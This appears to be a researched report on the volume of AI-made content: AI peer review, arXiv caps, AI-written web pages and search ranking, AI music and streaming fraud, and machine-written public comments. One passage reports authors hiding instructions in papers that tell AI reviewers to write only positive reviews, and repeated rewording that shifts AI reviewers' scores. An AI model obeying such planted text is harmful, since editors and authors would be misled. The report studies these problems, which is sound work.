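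AI can review a paper more thoroughly than a chatbot does when a reviewer simply pastes the paper in. For AAAI's 2026 meeting, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues built a system that examined each paper in five stages, ran code to check calculations, searched the literature and then criticised its own draft (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). It reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day for under a dollar each. Every review was labelled as AI-written, and none gave a score.

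In the 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, most of all for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made too much of minor issues and contained more errors than human ones. Answering was voluntary, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views. The pilot may have improved the checking, but it replaced no human reviewer and gave the volunteers more to read. Respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long.

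Whether AI could replace some reviewers depends partly on how much the reviews differ. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, 60 percent of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed, compared with 48 percent from the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2, so the gap may now be wider. But two AI reviewers raised the same issue more often than two humans did, with an overlap of 21 percent against 3 percent, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human.

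The best evidence about rules for reviewers comes from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment at ICML 2026. Some reviewers were assigned to a complete ban on language models, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of papers under the ban and 26.5 percent under the looser rule, and average scores were almost identical.

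In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5 percent of those under the looser rule admitted a use that it forbade. The two groups therefore behaved more alike than the rules intended, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the policy than about the effect of AI. Reviewers who used AI said that it saved them time, which would increase reviewing capacity, but nobody timed them.

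Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. Some have put hidden instructions in their papers for any AI system that reads them, such as an order to write only a positive review. ICML's organisers used the same method to catch reviewers who broke the rules by giving submissions to a model. They identified several hundred reviews produced this way, and the conference then rejected papers that those reviewers had submitted themselves.

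Hidden text is fairly easy to look for, but it is harder to stop an author from repeatedly running a paper through an AI reviewer and adjusting the wording until the verdict improves. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 studies and institutional records and found that experiments have repeatedly shifted AI reviewers' judgments without any improvement in the underlying evidence. They add that a higher score for the same results could also come from a clearer explanation, which is a legitimate gain, and that these experiments do not show an effect on real decisions. The risk is greater because AI reviewers are similar, so wording that raises one reviewer's score may raise the others' too.

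Official AI reviews are safest when they supplement human judgment, as at AAAI. Used this way, they improve checking more than they reduce the volunteer reviewers' work.

### Objections to caps

Avasthi (2026), who campaigns for wider use of preprints, argues that arXiv's cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time moderators have. People working with AI and automated laboratories can now go from a question to a result in days, and the fastest reach the cap first. Avasthi would prefer automated checks that statistics match the deposited data, and quick approval for papers that link to their data, code and a record of how AI was used.

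The October total shows that the cap has not slowed arXiv as a whole. Even before the cap, good papers waited days or weeks because moderators had limited time. If moderators are close to capacity, removing a few papers from each heavy submitter could shorten the wait for everyone else. arXiv's published figures do not yet show whether this has happened.

The objection is stronger for some submitters. Avasthi mentions a student posting thesis chapters and a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work. Each may need a third slot in one month and none for the rest of the year. A moderator's mistaken rejection also uses up a slot.

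An annual limit per person would suit them better. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, set one in 2025, allowing each principal investigator six grant applications per calendar year. It did so after finding that some researchers had submitted large numbers of applications, in one case more than 40 in a single round.

Automatic checks would help most with fabricated papers, since it is hard to fake a full trail of data and code for work that nobody did. They would help less with thin papers, whose results are real but trivial and so pass every test of their data. Avasthi does not see thin papers as a problem and wants more small, unfinished results online, while arXiv asks for complete and polished work. Better software will not settle this disagreement, which is partly about what a preprint server is for.

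A second objection is that the cap is easy to evade. It counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so co-authors can take turns submitting. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, and Avasthi points out that a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, could do so too. The October record is consistent with such rotation, but it could equally have come from new submitters or from people who had never reached two papers a month.

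Evading the limit is harder for people who work alone. Lin and colleagues found a growing number of authors who had posted more than three review articles in one month with fewer than two collaborators. These authors have almost nobody who could submit papers for them, and the endorsement rule makes new accounts harder to open. The NIH prevents applicants from dividing submissions among collaborators by counting an application against every principal investigator named on it. On arXiv, counting every author would be too strict, because a physicist in a collaboration of hundreds could reach the limit without writing any of the papers.

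The third objection is that a cap ignores how AI helps people who write in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues concluded that language models lower barriers for researchers who are not native English speakers. But *Organization Science* found that its editors desk-rejected papers from teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language about 32 percentage points more often than other papers, after allowing for readability and AI use. Heavier AI use did not narrow that gap.

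The pattern differed slightly among papers that reached reviewers, where heavier AI use was associated with more rejections for teams in English-speaking countries but not for other teams. Gartenberg and colleagues interpret this as the absence of an extra penalty, though a team's location is only a rough guide to its first language.

The two studies are compatible, since AI may help people post more papers without improving their chances at a selective journal. arXiv's cap limits how many papers someone submits, whatever tools they used. A researcher who uses AI to turn rough drafts into good English can still submit 24 papers a year. A ban on AI-written text would harm that researcher much more than the cap does, and so would an editor who rejected papers for a high Pangram score.

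## Web search and mass-produced pages

The curl maintainers and the journal editors had to look at everything they received, but people who search the web rarely look past the first ten results because the search engine has already filtered out the rest. So publishers can add millions of poor pages without searchers noticing, as long as the search engine keeps filtering well.

### How a search engine chooses ten results

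A search engine uses a crawler, a program that follows links across the web and copies the pages it reaches. The engine lists the words on each page in an index, then finds the pages that match a query and ranks them. Early ranking used simple clues, such as how often the query's words appeared on a page and whether they were in its title. Google added PageRank, which scores a page by the number and importance of the pages that link to it. Since 2015, Google has also used machine learning to work out what the searcher means, according to *The enshittification of online search?* (2025).

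Extra pages harm searchers only when the search engine wrongly ranks them among the top results. Suppose fifty good pages answer a query, someone publishes 10,000 poor ones, and the engine mistakes one poor page in 10,000 for a top result. One of the top ten results is then poor. If the publisher produces 50,000 poor pages instead, five of the ten are poor. To keep its results as good as before, the engine would have to cut its error rate per page to a fifth.

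Publishers have exploited such errors since the 1990s. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) describes pages stuffed with search terms, artificial links between sites, and tricks that hide a page's real content. Milder tuning of pages to rank well, known as search engine optimisation (SEO), is a large industry. One study classed 58 percent of more than 250,000 search results as certainly optimised, according to *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024). Some of this tuning, such as giving a page a clear title, also helps readers.

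Search results can also get worse because people stop publishing good pages. Someone who earns a living from ads on careful repair guides needs visitors, and may stop writing if those visitors go elsewhere. Better ranking can't make up for guides that were never written. This decline would be slower than a flood of spam and much harder to measure.

When weak pages crowd better ones out of search results, the harm comes from volume. Ten rewrites of the same article would push a more useful page off the list even if all of them were accurate and honestly labelled.

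### How much of the web is AI-made

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the newest and largest count in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran them through an open version of Pangram, the detector that *Organization Science* used. They also scored the English pages with Binoculars, a detector that measures how predictable a text is to language models. They estimated the rate of false positives from pages that predate 2022, when AI text was rare, and subtracted it. Pangram's maker supplied free credits but had no say in the research.

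Other researchers have counted different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports the share of English pages flagged by the same open detector. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only newly published sites, using the Internet Archive's copies of old web pages. The researchers chose Pangram's commercial detector after testing four, then obtained a grant from the company to pay for it. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search marketing company Graphite, covers articles and averages the results of three commercial detectors, each of which misjudged at most about 2 percent of test articles.

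*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan et al., 2026) ran 15 pages from each site through Binoculars to find sites whose prose was mostly AI-written. The method wrongly flagged only 0.12 percent of human-written test sites.

| Study | What it counted | Sample | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with AI-written or AI-edited text | 5.1 million pages, 2019 to August 2026 | 24% in August 2026 |
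| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | 490,000 pages, 2021 to July 2026 | 10% in July 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English sites | 33 monthly samples, to May 2025 | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | New English articles | 55,400 articles, 2020 to March 2026 | About 50% since early 2025 |
| He and Govindan | Sites with mostly AI-written prose | 117,069 English sites, 2020 to July 2026 | 25% of sites first archived in early 2025 |

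Signs of AI are more common among new pages than across the whole web because old pages stay online. Bestvater and colleagues found them in 35 percent of the July 2026 pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but the Pew Research Center notes that only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a date.

The two estimates for the whole web are harder to reconcile. Among English-language pages alone, Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33 percent, more than three times Pew's figure. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters and adjusted for AI text that their detectors miss. These choices raise the estimate, though perhaps not by enough to explain the whole difference. Both estimates are far below the 90 percent that a 2022 Europol report expected by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

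The studies also report different trends. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of the whole web grew by 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year afterward. Both could be right. If half of new articles are AI-made, the AI share of the whole web keeps rising as they join and replace older ones, and Visokay and colleagues also count pages that are not articles, such as company websites.

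Detectors add uncertainty because they fall behind the models. In September 2026, after the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool, He and Govindan generated 67 new sites with it, and their method caught none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector caught all the new Wix sites, but running it on their full sample would have cost more than 300 times as much. He and Govindan's figures are therefore lower bounds, and the dip they found among sites from late 2025 may only mean that their method misses sites made with newer models.

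Most of these pages do not seem to be false. Dolezal and colleagues used a language model to pull factual claims from their sampled sites and asked 50 people to check them against reliable sources. Months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher error rate, although most Americans in an accompanying survey believed AI was making false information more common. With only 33 monthly averages, the comparison could have missed a modest rise in errors. AI-written sites were about a third more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, so a searcher who opens a second one probably learns less from it.

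### How many reach the top results

The number of AI-written pages on the web is a poor guide to how often people see them in search results. Visokay and colleagues estimated that AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages from the least-linked domains, such as small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6 percent of pages from the few hundred most-linked ones. Four-fifths of the growth since 2021 came from domains with few links. A ranking system that favours well-linked sites would rank much of this material lower even if it could not recognise AI text.

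AI-made articles may rank lower on Google than human-written ones. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* collected the first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. A detector made by the company Surfer classed 14 percent of the articles as AI-made, but only 7 percent of those in first place. When a human-written page and an AI-made one appeared for the same term, the human-written one tended to rank higher.

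In Graphite's own test, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human articles as AI-generated, which matters when the shares are this small. If that rate holds at every rank, the true AI shares are about 10 percent overall and 3 percent in first place. Graphite's customers pay for help with ranking, so a finding that cheap AI articles rank badly may suit its business. Graphite did not examine articles that AI drafted and people then heavily edited.

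He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 wikiHow articles between February and August 2025, and 43.8 percent of the searches returned at least one mostly AI-written site in the top ten. These sites ranked almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12, compared with 11 for the others.

The 43.8 percent is consistent with only about one result in eighteen coming from such a site. If those results were spread at random, the chance of at least one in ten results would be 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44 percent. So the typical search still returned nine or ten results from other sites. But He and Govindan could classify fewer than a third of the 59,046 sites that appeared, since the rest had too little suitable text. They did not count any unclassified site as AI-made, so the true share was probably higher.

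The two studies do not show that Google filters better than Bing, because they used different detectors, and one counted articles across ten topics while the other counted whole sites in answers to how-to questions.

### Content farms

A content farm publishes cheap pages in bulk to attract visitors from search engines and earns money from the ads they see. The business is older than generative AI, but it used to need many low-paid writers. He and Govindan grouped sites that shared an advertising account, and the largest group consisted of 18 AI-made sites. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and together they had published more than 290,000 posts. A person writing three posts a day would need about 265 years to write that many.

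Each of the 18 sites credited all its articles to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Honest bylines would remove this deception, but the articles would still compete with other recipe pages for the same ten places in search results.

Many of the AI-made sites in the Common Crawl sample belonged to ordinary businesses such as plumbers and clinics. Nearly 80 percent of the AI-made sites had a clear financial motive, such as advertising or selling something, compared with 60 percent of other sites. They were also less likely to offer subscriptions or newsletters, which suggests that their owners expected visitors to come once from a search and not return. A content farm can work this way because, unlike a site that depends on regular readers, it only needs to rank in search results and get a click.

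Some site owners take over a domain name that already has a reputation. CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in the 1990s and later carried generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Another group of 32 nearly identical sites had no advertisements but linked to other sites through SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to raise their search rankings. Propaganda networks also publish in bulk, partly to influence chatbots.

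### Google's rule against scaled content abuse

In March 2024, Google replaced its spam rule against automatically generated text with one against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. The new rule applies whether people, software or both wrote the pages, so a company can publish AI-written help pages without breaking it. Two related rules cover old domains bought for their reputation, as CGS.org seems to have been, and respected sites that rent out space to publishers who want to benefit from the site's ranking.

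Google's rule change is suited to preventing harm from volume because it concerns the purpose and number of pages. A ban on AI text would have required Google to detect it reliably, and would have penalized small businesses that used a chatbot to tidy their websites. The actual rule is also hard to enforce, because Google has to infer a publisher's motive from the pages.

When Google announced the rule and changes to its ranking system, it expected them to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40 percent. In April, after completing the changes, it reported a reduction of 45 percent. It did not publish the data or explain how it decided which pages were unoriginal, so nobody outside the company could check the figure.

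There is little evidence from outside Google on whether the rule has worked. Graphite found that AI had written 12 percent of articles in Google's results in May 2024 and 14 percent a year later, but it changed detectors between the two measurements and considers the difference meaningless. It had no figure from before the rule. The AI share is also a poor test of the rule, because Google may have removed many worthless pages and useful AI-written pages may have replaced them.

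*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) is closer to a before-and-after comparison. Its authors collected results for the same queries from October 2023 onward, a period that included the March 2024 changes. They concluded that Google's three core updates and two spam updates had little effect on the average quality of the domains in its results. The individual pages changed much more. For a sample of 301 queries that had triggered quality warnings, only about 36 percent of the October results still appeared by March 2024. Because the authors scored domains and not pages, they could have missed Google replacing thin articles with better ones from similar sites. They also warn that the average may hide changes for particular searches.

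### Has search become worse?

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), the best-known study of the question, predates the rule. Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the results of 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most results contained affiliate links, which pay the publisher when a reader buys something, although only a small share of product reviews on the web have them. Higher-ranked pages were more heavily optimised and showed more signs of weak writing. Ranking updates helped, but mostly for a short time.

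The study is good evidence that commercial pages outranked better ones in one profitable kind of search. It is weaker evidence of decline, because it covered a single year, with no earlier decade for comparison, and did not measure how much of the text AI had written. Google objected that product reviews do not represent search as a whole.

Since then, researchers have established that AI-made pages are common and that some rank well, but not that the typical search is less useful than it was in 2022. Showing that would require people to judge the results of the same searches by the same standard over several years, which none of the studies above did. The case for degradation is strongest for how-to questions and product reviews, where clicks earn money and generic text can pass for an answer. Searches for a particular company or government office are less vulnerable because few other pages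 can compete for them.

Independent measurement is also becoming harder. Since September 2026, Google has served altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings, according to trade reports cited in *User First Intelligence* (2026). In those reports, the affected share of pages ranges from 5 to 20 percent, depending on the tracker. Researchers who rely on tracker data could mistake a change in what Google sends to trackers for a change in what people see.

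### Traffic lost to AI answers

Many publishers say that search has harmed them, but they often mean that Google now answers users' questions itself. Its AI Overviews, which reached all American users in May 2024, place a written summary above the links. Publishers could lose visitors this way even if the web had no AI-made pages, so stricter spam rules would not bring those visitors back.

The losses appear substantial for factual material. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, cite an estimate that AI Overviews cut views of Wikipedia pages by about 15 percent, and a field experiment in which the overviews cut clicks to ordinary search results by 38 percent.

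Their own study found a gain for Reddit, a discussion site. Google does not use Reddit's adult communities in its summaries, so the study compared those communities with the rest, before and after the summaries spread to six more countries in August 2024. Across 105,012 communities, daily comments rose 12 percent more where the summaries could cite the discussion. The effect on comments was more than twice as large in communities about advice and personal experience as in factual ones, presumably because a summary can name the capital of France but can't describe what living in Paris is like. Most of the advantage for experience-based communities disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page.

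Adult communities may differ from others in ways that affect their growth, and comments are not the same as visits. The study also found no clear effect on the number of new posts, which more closely measures whether people keep writing the pages that search engines need. A fall in visits could eventually lead publishers who depend on advertising to write less, but the evidence so far is mostly about visits.

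## AI-made music on streaming services

Music streaming services such as Spotify and Deezer sell access to many millions of songs for a monthly fee. Musicians usually use a distribution company to deliver their tracks to several services at once. Listeners hear only what they look up or what the service recommends, so large numbers of new tracks may never reach them, just as large numbers of web pages may never reach the first page of search results. Deezer, a French service, is a good place to test this because since January 2025 it has counted the AI-made tracks it receives.

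### Uploads and listening on Deezer

Wendel (2026), writing for Deezer in October, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days they made up more than half of all new tracks. They attracted only 1 to 3 percent of plays. Deezer judged up to 85 percent of plays of AI-made tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, which usually means that software played the tracks to earn money.

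The earlier figures in the table come from Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) and from press coverage of its counts, including StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads*, Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer* and VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams*.

| Date | AI-made tracks per day | Share of all new tracks |
|---|---|---|
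| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% |
| April 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% |
| June to October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

Nobody outside Deezer has checked these counts, and the company sells its detection software to other music companies, so it gains if people think the problem is large. Its totals are also hard to reconcile. Deezer detected 13.4 million AI-made tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million in total by the end of August 2026. Even 90,000 a day for the first eight months of 2026 would bring the total to only about 35 million. The 42 million figure may include older tracks that the software found in the existing catalogue.

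Press reports have sometimes gone further than the data. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) reported that most of these tracks exist to commit fraud. Deezer draws the same conclusion, but its 85 percent figure is a share of plays, not of tracks. Most of the tracks could come from hobbyists and have no listeners, while a few people running bots account for most of the plays.

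### Why so few people hear the new tracks

At three minutes each, a day's 90,000 uploads would take more than six months to play, so no listener sorts through them all. Most of the main ways people find music favour songs that are already known. People usually search for an artist or song they already know. Automatic recommendations tend to rely on what other listeners have played, so a new track has little chance at first. Staff-made playlists have room for few tracks.

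The upload share also covers only one day's new tracks, while the listening share covers the whole catalogue, including decades of famous recordings. So even new human-made tracks would have a much smaller share of listening than of uploads.

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) also attributes the low listening share to the company's policy of leaving every track it identifies as AI-made out of its automatic recommendations and staff playlists. That is plausible, but Deezer has published no listening figures from before the policy for comparison.

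The share of plays going to AI-made tracks has risen despite the policy. It was about 0.5 percent in September 2025, when Deezer judged up to 70 percent of those plays fraudulent, so genuine plays of AI-made tracks made up at least 0.15 percent of all plays. The share reported in 2026 was 1 to 3 percent. If the 85 percent fraud figure still holds, genuine plays made up at least 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all plays. Most of the growth in plays may therefore have come from bots, and people's interest in AI-made music may have grown much less than the number of tracks.

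### Whether the flood dilutes attention

Additional tracks dilute attention when they make a listener less likely to come across any particular song. Deezer's figures are good evidence that this effect is small for its listeners as a whole, since AI-made tracks can make up half of new uploads on some days but still receive very few genuine plays.

The effect could be larger for little-known artists. If they receive 5 percent of all plays, and every genuine play of an AI-made track would otherwise have gone to one of them, then AI-made tracks, at 0.45 percent of plays, would take 9 percent of those artists' plays. The real figure could be much lower, because some people play AI-made tracks when they would otherwise have played a famous song or nothing. Deezer's July announcement does not show how plays are split between new and established artists.

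Other services may also differ from Deezer, particularly if they recommend AI-made music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that more than 53,000 people moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, and that nearly 57 percent of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Ipsos also surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for the report, and 74 percent of those who used streaming services thought they had no such tracks. If the two groups are alike, at least 31 percent of users have AI-made music in their playlists without realising it.

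People who switch to Deezer may not be typical, since they might be unusually keen listeners with long playlists. One track among hundreds is also a very small share of someone's listening. Still, the finding suggests that AI-made music reaches ordinary listeners more often than Deezer's figure of 1 to 3 percent implies.

### How fake plays take money from other artists

Most services pay royalties from pools. *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), a US Department of Justice indictment for streaming fraud, describes the usual arrangement. The service sets aside a percentage of its revenue for the owners of recordings and another for songwriters. It divides each pool in proportion to plays, so an artist with 1 percent of the plays receives 1 percent of the money.

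An upload that nobody plays takes nothing from other artists' royalties, but an automated play takes as much as a real one. Suppose a service has a monthly royalty pool of $1 million and 200 million genuine plays. A fraudster uploads AI-made tracks and has bots play them 20 million times.

| | Without bots | With bots |
|---|---|---|
| Total plays | 200 million | 220 million |
| Payment per play | 0.50 cents | 0.45 cents |
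| Artist with 1 million genuine plays | $5,000 | $4,545 |
| Fraudster | $0 | $90,909 |

The artist loses $455 even though no fan has stopped listening and nobody has heard the fraudster's tracks. The example leaves out the bot accounts' subscription fees, which return a little money to the pool.

The service pays out the same $1 million in both cases, so other artists bear the loss. A service therefore has less financial reason to look for fake plays than a bank has to look for forged cheques.

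Genuine plays of AI-made music also take a share of the royalty pool, and would do so even if every track were accurately labeled. This is ordinary competition for listeners, though human musicians may object to it. Fake plays are a harm from deception, because the payment depends on the false belief that a person was listening. One play earns about half a cent, so fake plays, like astroturfing, earn much only in large numbers.

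### Michael Smith's automated listeners

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, ran the best-documented fraud of this kind from 2017 to 2024. According to the indictment, he opened thousands of accounts under invented names on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music, and used software to play songs he owned. In October 2017 he calculated that 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 plays. At half a cent per play, that came to $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

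He had to spread the plays across many songs, because a billion plays of one unknown song would have attracted attention. He first used a music publicist's catalogue, then tried selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In October 2018 he told two associates, "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams."

From 2018 the head of an AI music company supplied the songs, at first thousands a week and eventually hundreds of thousands in all. Smith gave them randomly generated titles and credited them to invented artists such as "Calm Baseball" and "Camel Edible". In June 2019 he reported earning about $110,000 a month and asked for another 10,000 songs to spread the plays across more tracks.

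Smith's bots produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). Spread over 300,000 songs, that would be about 270 plays each, or nine a day. AI-made music helped Smith by making the fake listening hard to notice, whether or not anyone would have enjoyed the songs.

A distributor questioned one of Smith's songs in March 2018 and planned to remove all his releases that October, and a streaming service accused him of fraud in 2019. He denied it each time and carried on for years.

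He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The indictment had put his gains at more than $10 million, and he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. On 6 October 2026 Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Cooke (2026) reported in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had wanted nearly four years. His was the first conviction for streaming fraud in the United States, though Denmark had already convicted someone.

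Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had hardly affected any artist, but prosecutors and music industry groups disputed this. The arithmetic of the pool partly supports each side. If the pool in the example were a hundred times larger, with a hundred times as many genuine plays, the artist with a million plays would lose only $5 to the same 20 million fake ones, but the fraudster would still collect almost $100,000. A scheme can therefore take millions of dollars in total even when each artist loses too little to notice.

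### Tracks under a real artist's name

Another kind of deception is aimed at listeners. Someone might make a song with an imitation of a famous singer's voice and upload it under the singer's name. Fans find it by searching for the singer, so it avoids the main reason that AI-made tracks go unheard. One convincing track can deceive fans and hurt the singer's reputation and royalties. Software that looks for bots would not catch it, because real people play the track.

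Most people probably cannot tell AI-made songs from real ones by ear. In a blind test that Ipsos ran for Deezer in 2025, listeners heard two AI-made songs and one real one, and 97 percent failed to tell them apart. Someone guessing "AI" or "human" at random for each song would get all three right one time in eight, so listeners seem to have done worse than chance, unless many gave no answer.

No one has published a count of such impersonations comparable to Deezer's upload figures. The law firm Venable (2026) describes a streaming service that named impersonation and spam as major threats and removed more than 75 million spam tracks in twelve months. Spotify published the same figure in September 2025. That total covers all kinds of spam, so it does not show how many tracks used a real artist's name or how many were made with AI.

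### Demotion, removal and withheld payment

Deezer's software looks for traces that AI music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the sound, usually too faint for people to hear. In June 2025, before European labelling duties took effect, Deezer began putting a visible tag on albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks. It also withholds payment for plays it judges fraudulent. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete AI-made tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had played for six months. By the end of 2026 it plans to add a switch that removes AI-made music from a user's search results.

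Leaving tracks out of recommendations limits how much attention they take from other music, but it does not stop a fraud like Smith's, because his bots went directly to the songs he owned. Withholding payment works against bots if the service can recognise them, whether a person or a machine made the music.

Most fake plays on Deezer are of human-made music. The company judged 8 percent of all plays in 2025 to be fraudulent. Even if AI-made tracks had 3 percent of plays and 85 percent of those were fake, the fake ones would make up about 2.6 percent of all plays, or a third of the fraud. At AI-made music's share of listening in September 2025, they would account for about a twentieth of the fraud. A ban on AI-made music would therefore not have stopped most of the fake plays, and some fraudsters would have switched to human-made songs.

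Demotion can also harm human musicians whose tracks are wrongly flagged as AI-made. Deezer reports that its software misses about two in 1,000 AI-made tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made ones. If about 90,000 human-made tracks arrive each day, that could mean up to nine false flags a day, or about 3,300 a year. An unknown musician who loses recommendations could lose most of their potential audience. The error rates may rise as music generators change, as they did for the detectors that researchers used on web pages, although Deezer has worked on recognising generators new to its software.

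Spotify's removals target spam and impersonation, whichever tools the uploader used. Like Google's rule against scaled content abuse, this approach doesn't penalize a musician who honestly uses AI to make a few songs. But it gives listeners no reliable way to avoid AI-made music. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 41 percent of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, while 61 percent said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. Deezer's planned switch would serve both groups better than demoting such music for everyone, since each listener could decide whether to hear it.

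## Public comments sent in other people's names

Michael Smith could make money by faking listeners because streaming services pay by the number of plays. Lobbyists also have a reason to fake letter writers, because politicians and reporters notice how many letters a public body receives, even though the body does not have to decide by that number.

### What a comment period is for

Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, it publishes a proposal and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the agency to consider every relevant comment and explain its decision in light of them. It may disregard comments that are irrelevant, duplicated or clearly submitted under a false name. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer comments in federal jobs, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law does not require an agency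 to consider how many comments arrive. One letter that finds a mistake in a cost estimate should therefore matter more than ten thousand that simply object.

Elected officials also look at the number of comments. They have long used mail as a rough measure of opinion, because someone who takes the trouble to write probably cares about the subject. Reporters use the comment total in the same way, and until recently anyone could inflate it. Regulations.gov, where most federal agencies collect comments, asked people who attached a file how many people it represented and added the answer to the displayed total. In a test described in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) raised the total on one proposal from 310 to over a million by the next day. News reports said a plan to change federal grant rules had received 500,000 comments, when the true figure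 was about 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026.

Sending letters in other people's names is a form of astroturfing, so it can mislead officials about the strength of public opinion as well as use up staff time. If staff need one minute to read each of 20,000 emails, the reading takes 333 hours, more than eight working weeks for one person.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

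In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC, or about 49 cents each. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), it hired six firms to attract supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but the firms made up responses under real consumers' names without their consent. On the other side of the net neutrality debate, one college student in California apparently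 submitted about 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

Researchers could spot many of the fakes because software had built them from templates, swapping in synonyms. A sentence with eight slots and three options for each has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, but they all have the same structure. After researchers filtered out the copies, about 800,000 comments looked unique and authentic, and by some estimates more than 99 percent of those supported keeping the rules. That figure does not measure public opinion, since people who write their own letters to a regulator are not typical of the public.

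The commission repealed the rules by three votes to two. It had proposed the repeal before any comments arrived, so the vote is not evidence that the fake ones worked.

Three of the firms settled with the attorney general in 2021, about four years after the comment period, and three more later paid $615,000, according to Fox Business' *'Secret campaign' used thousands of New Yorkers' identities without consent*. Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* reports that three firms had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns, which produced about a million more fake comments and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions.

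### Machine-written letters before ChatGPT

With language models, fake comments no longer had to share a template. Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes an early demonstration he carried out in October 2019 as a Harvard undergraduate. Idaho had asked for federal permission to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss took 18,896 comments on similar plans in 17 other states, replaced the place names with Idaho ones, and used them to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model generated 179,034 comments, of which he read about 2,000 and kept 1,001.

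Weiss's program submitted the comments over four days, and they made up 55 percent of the 1,810 the government received. The website appeared to block his computer after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss put the cost at under $100, or less than ten cents per comment. When the comment period closed, he told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

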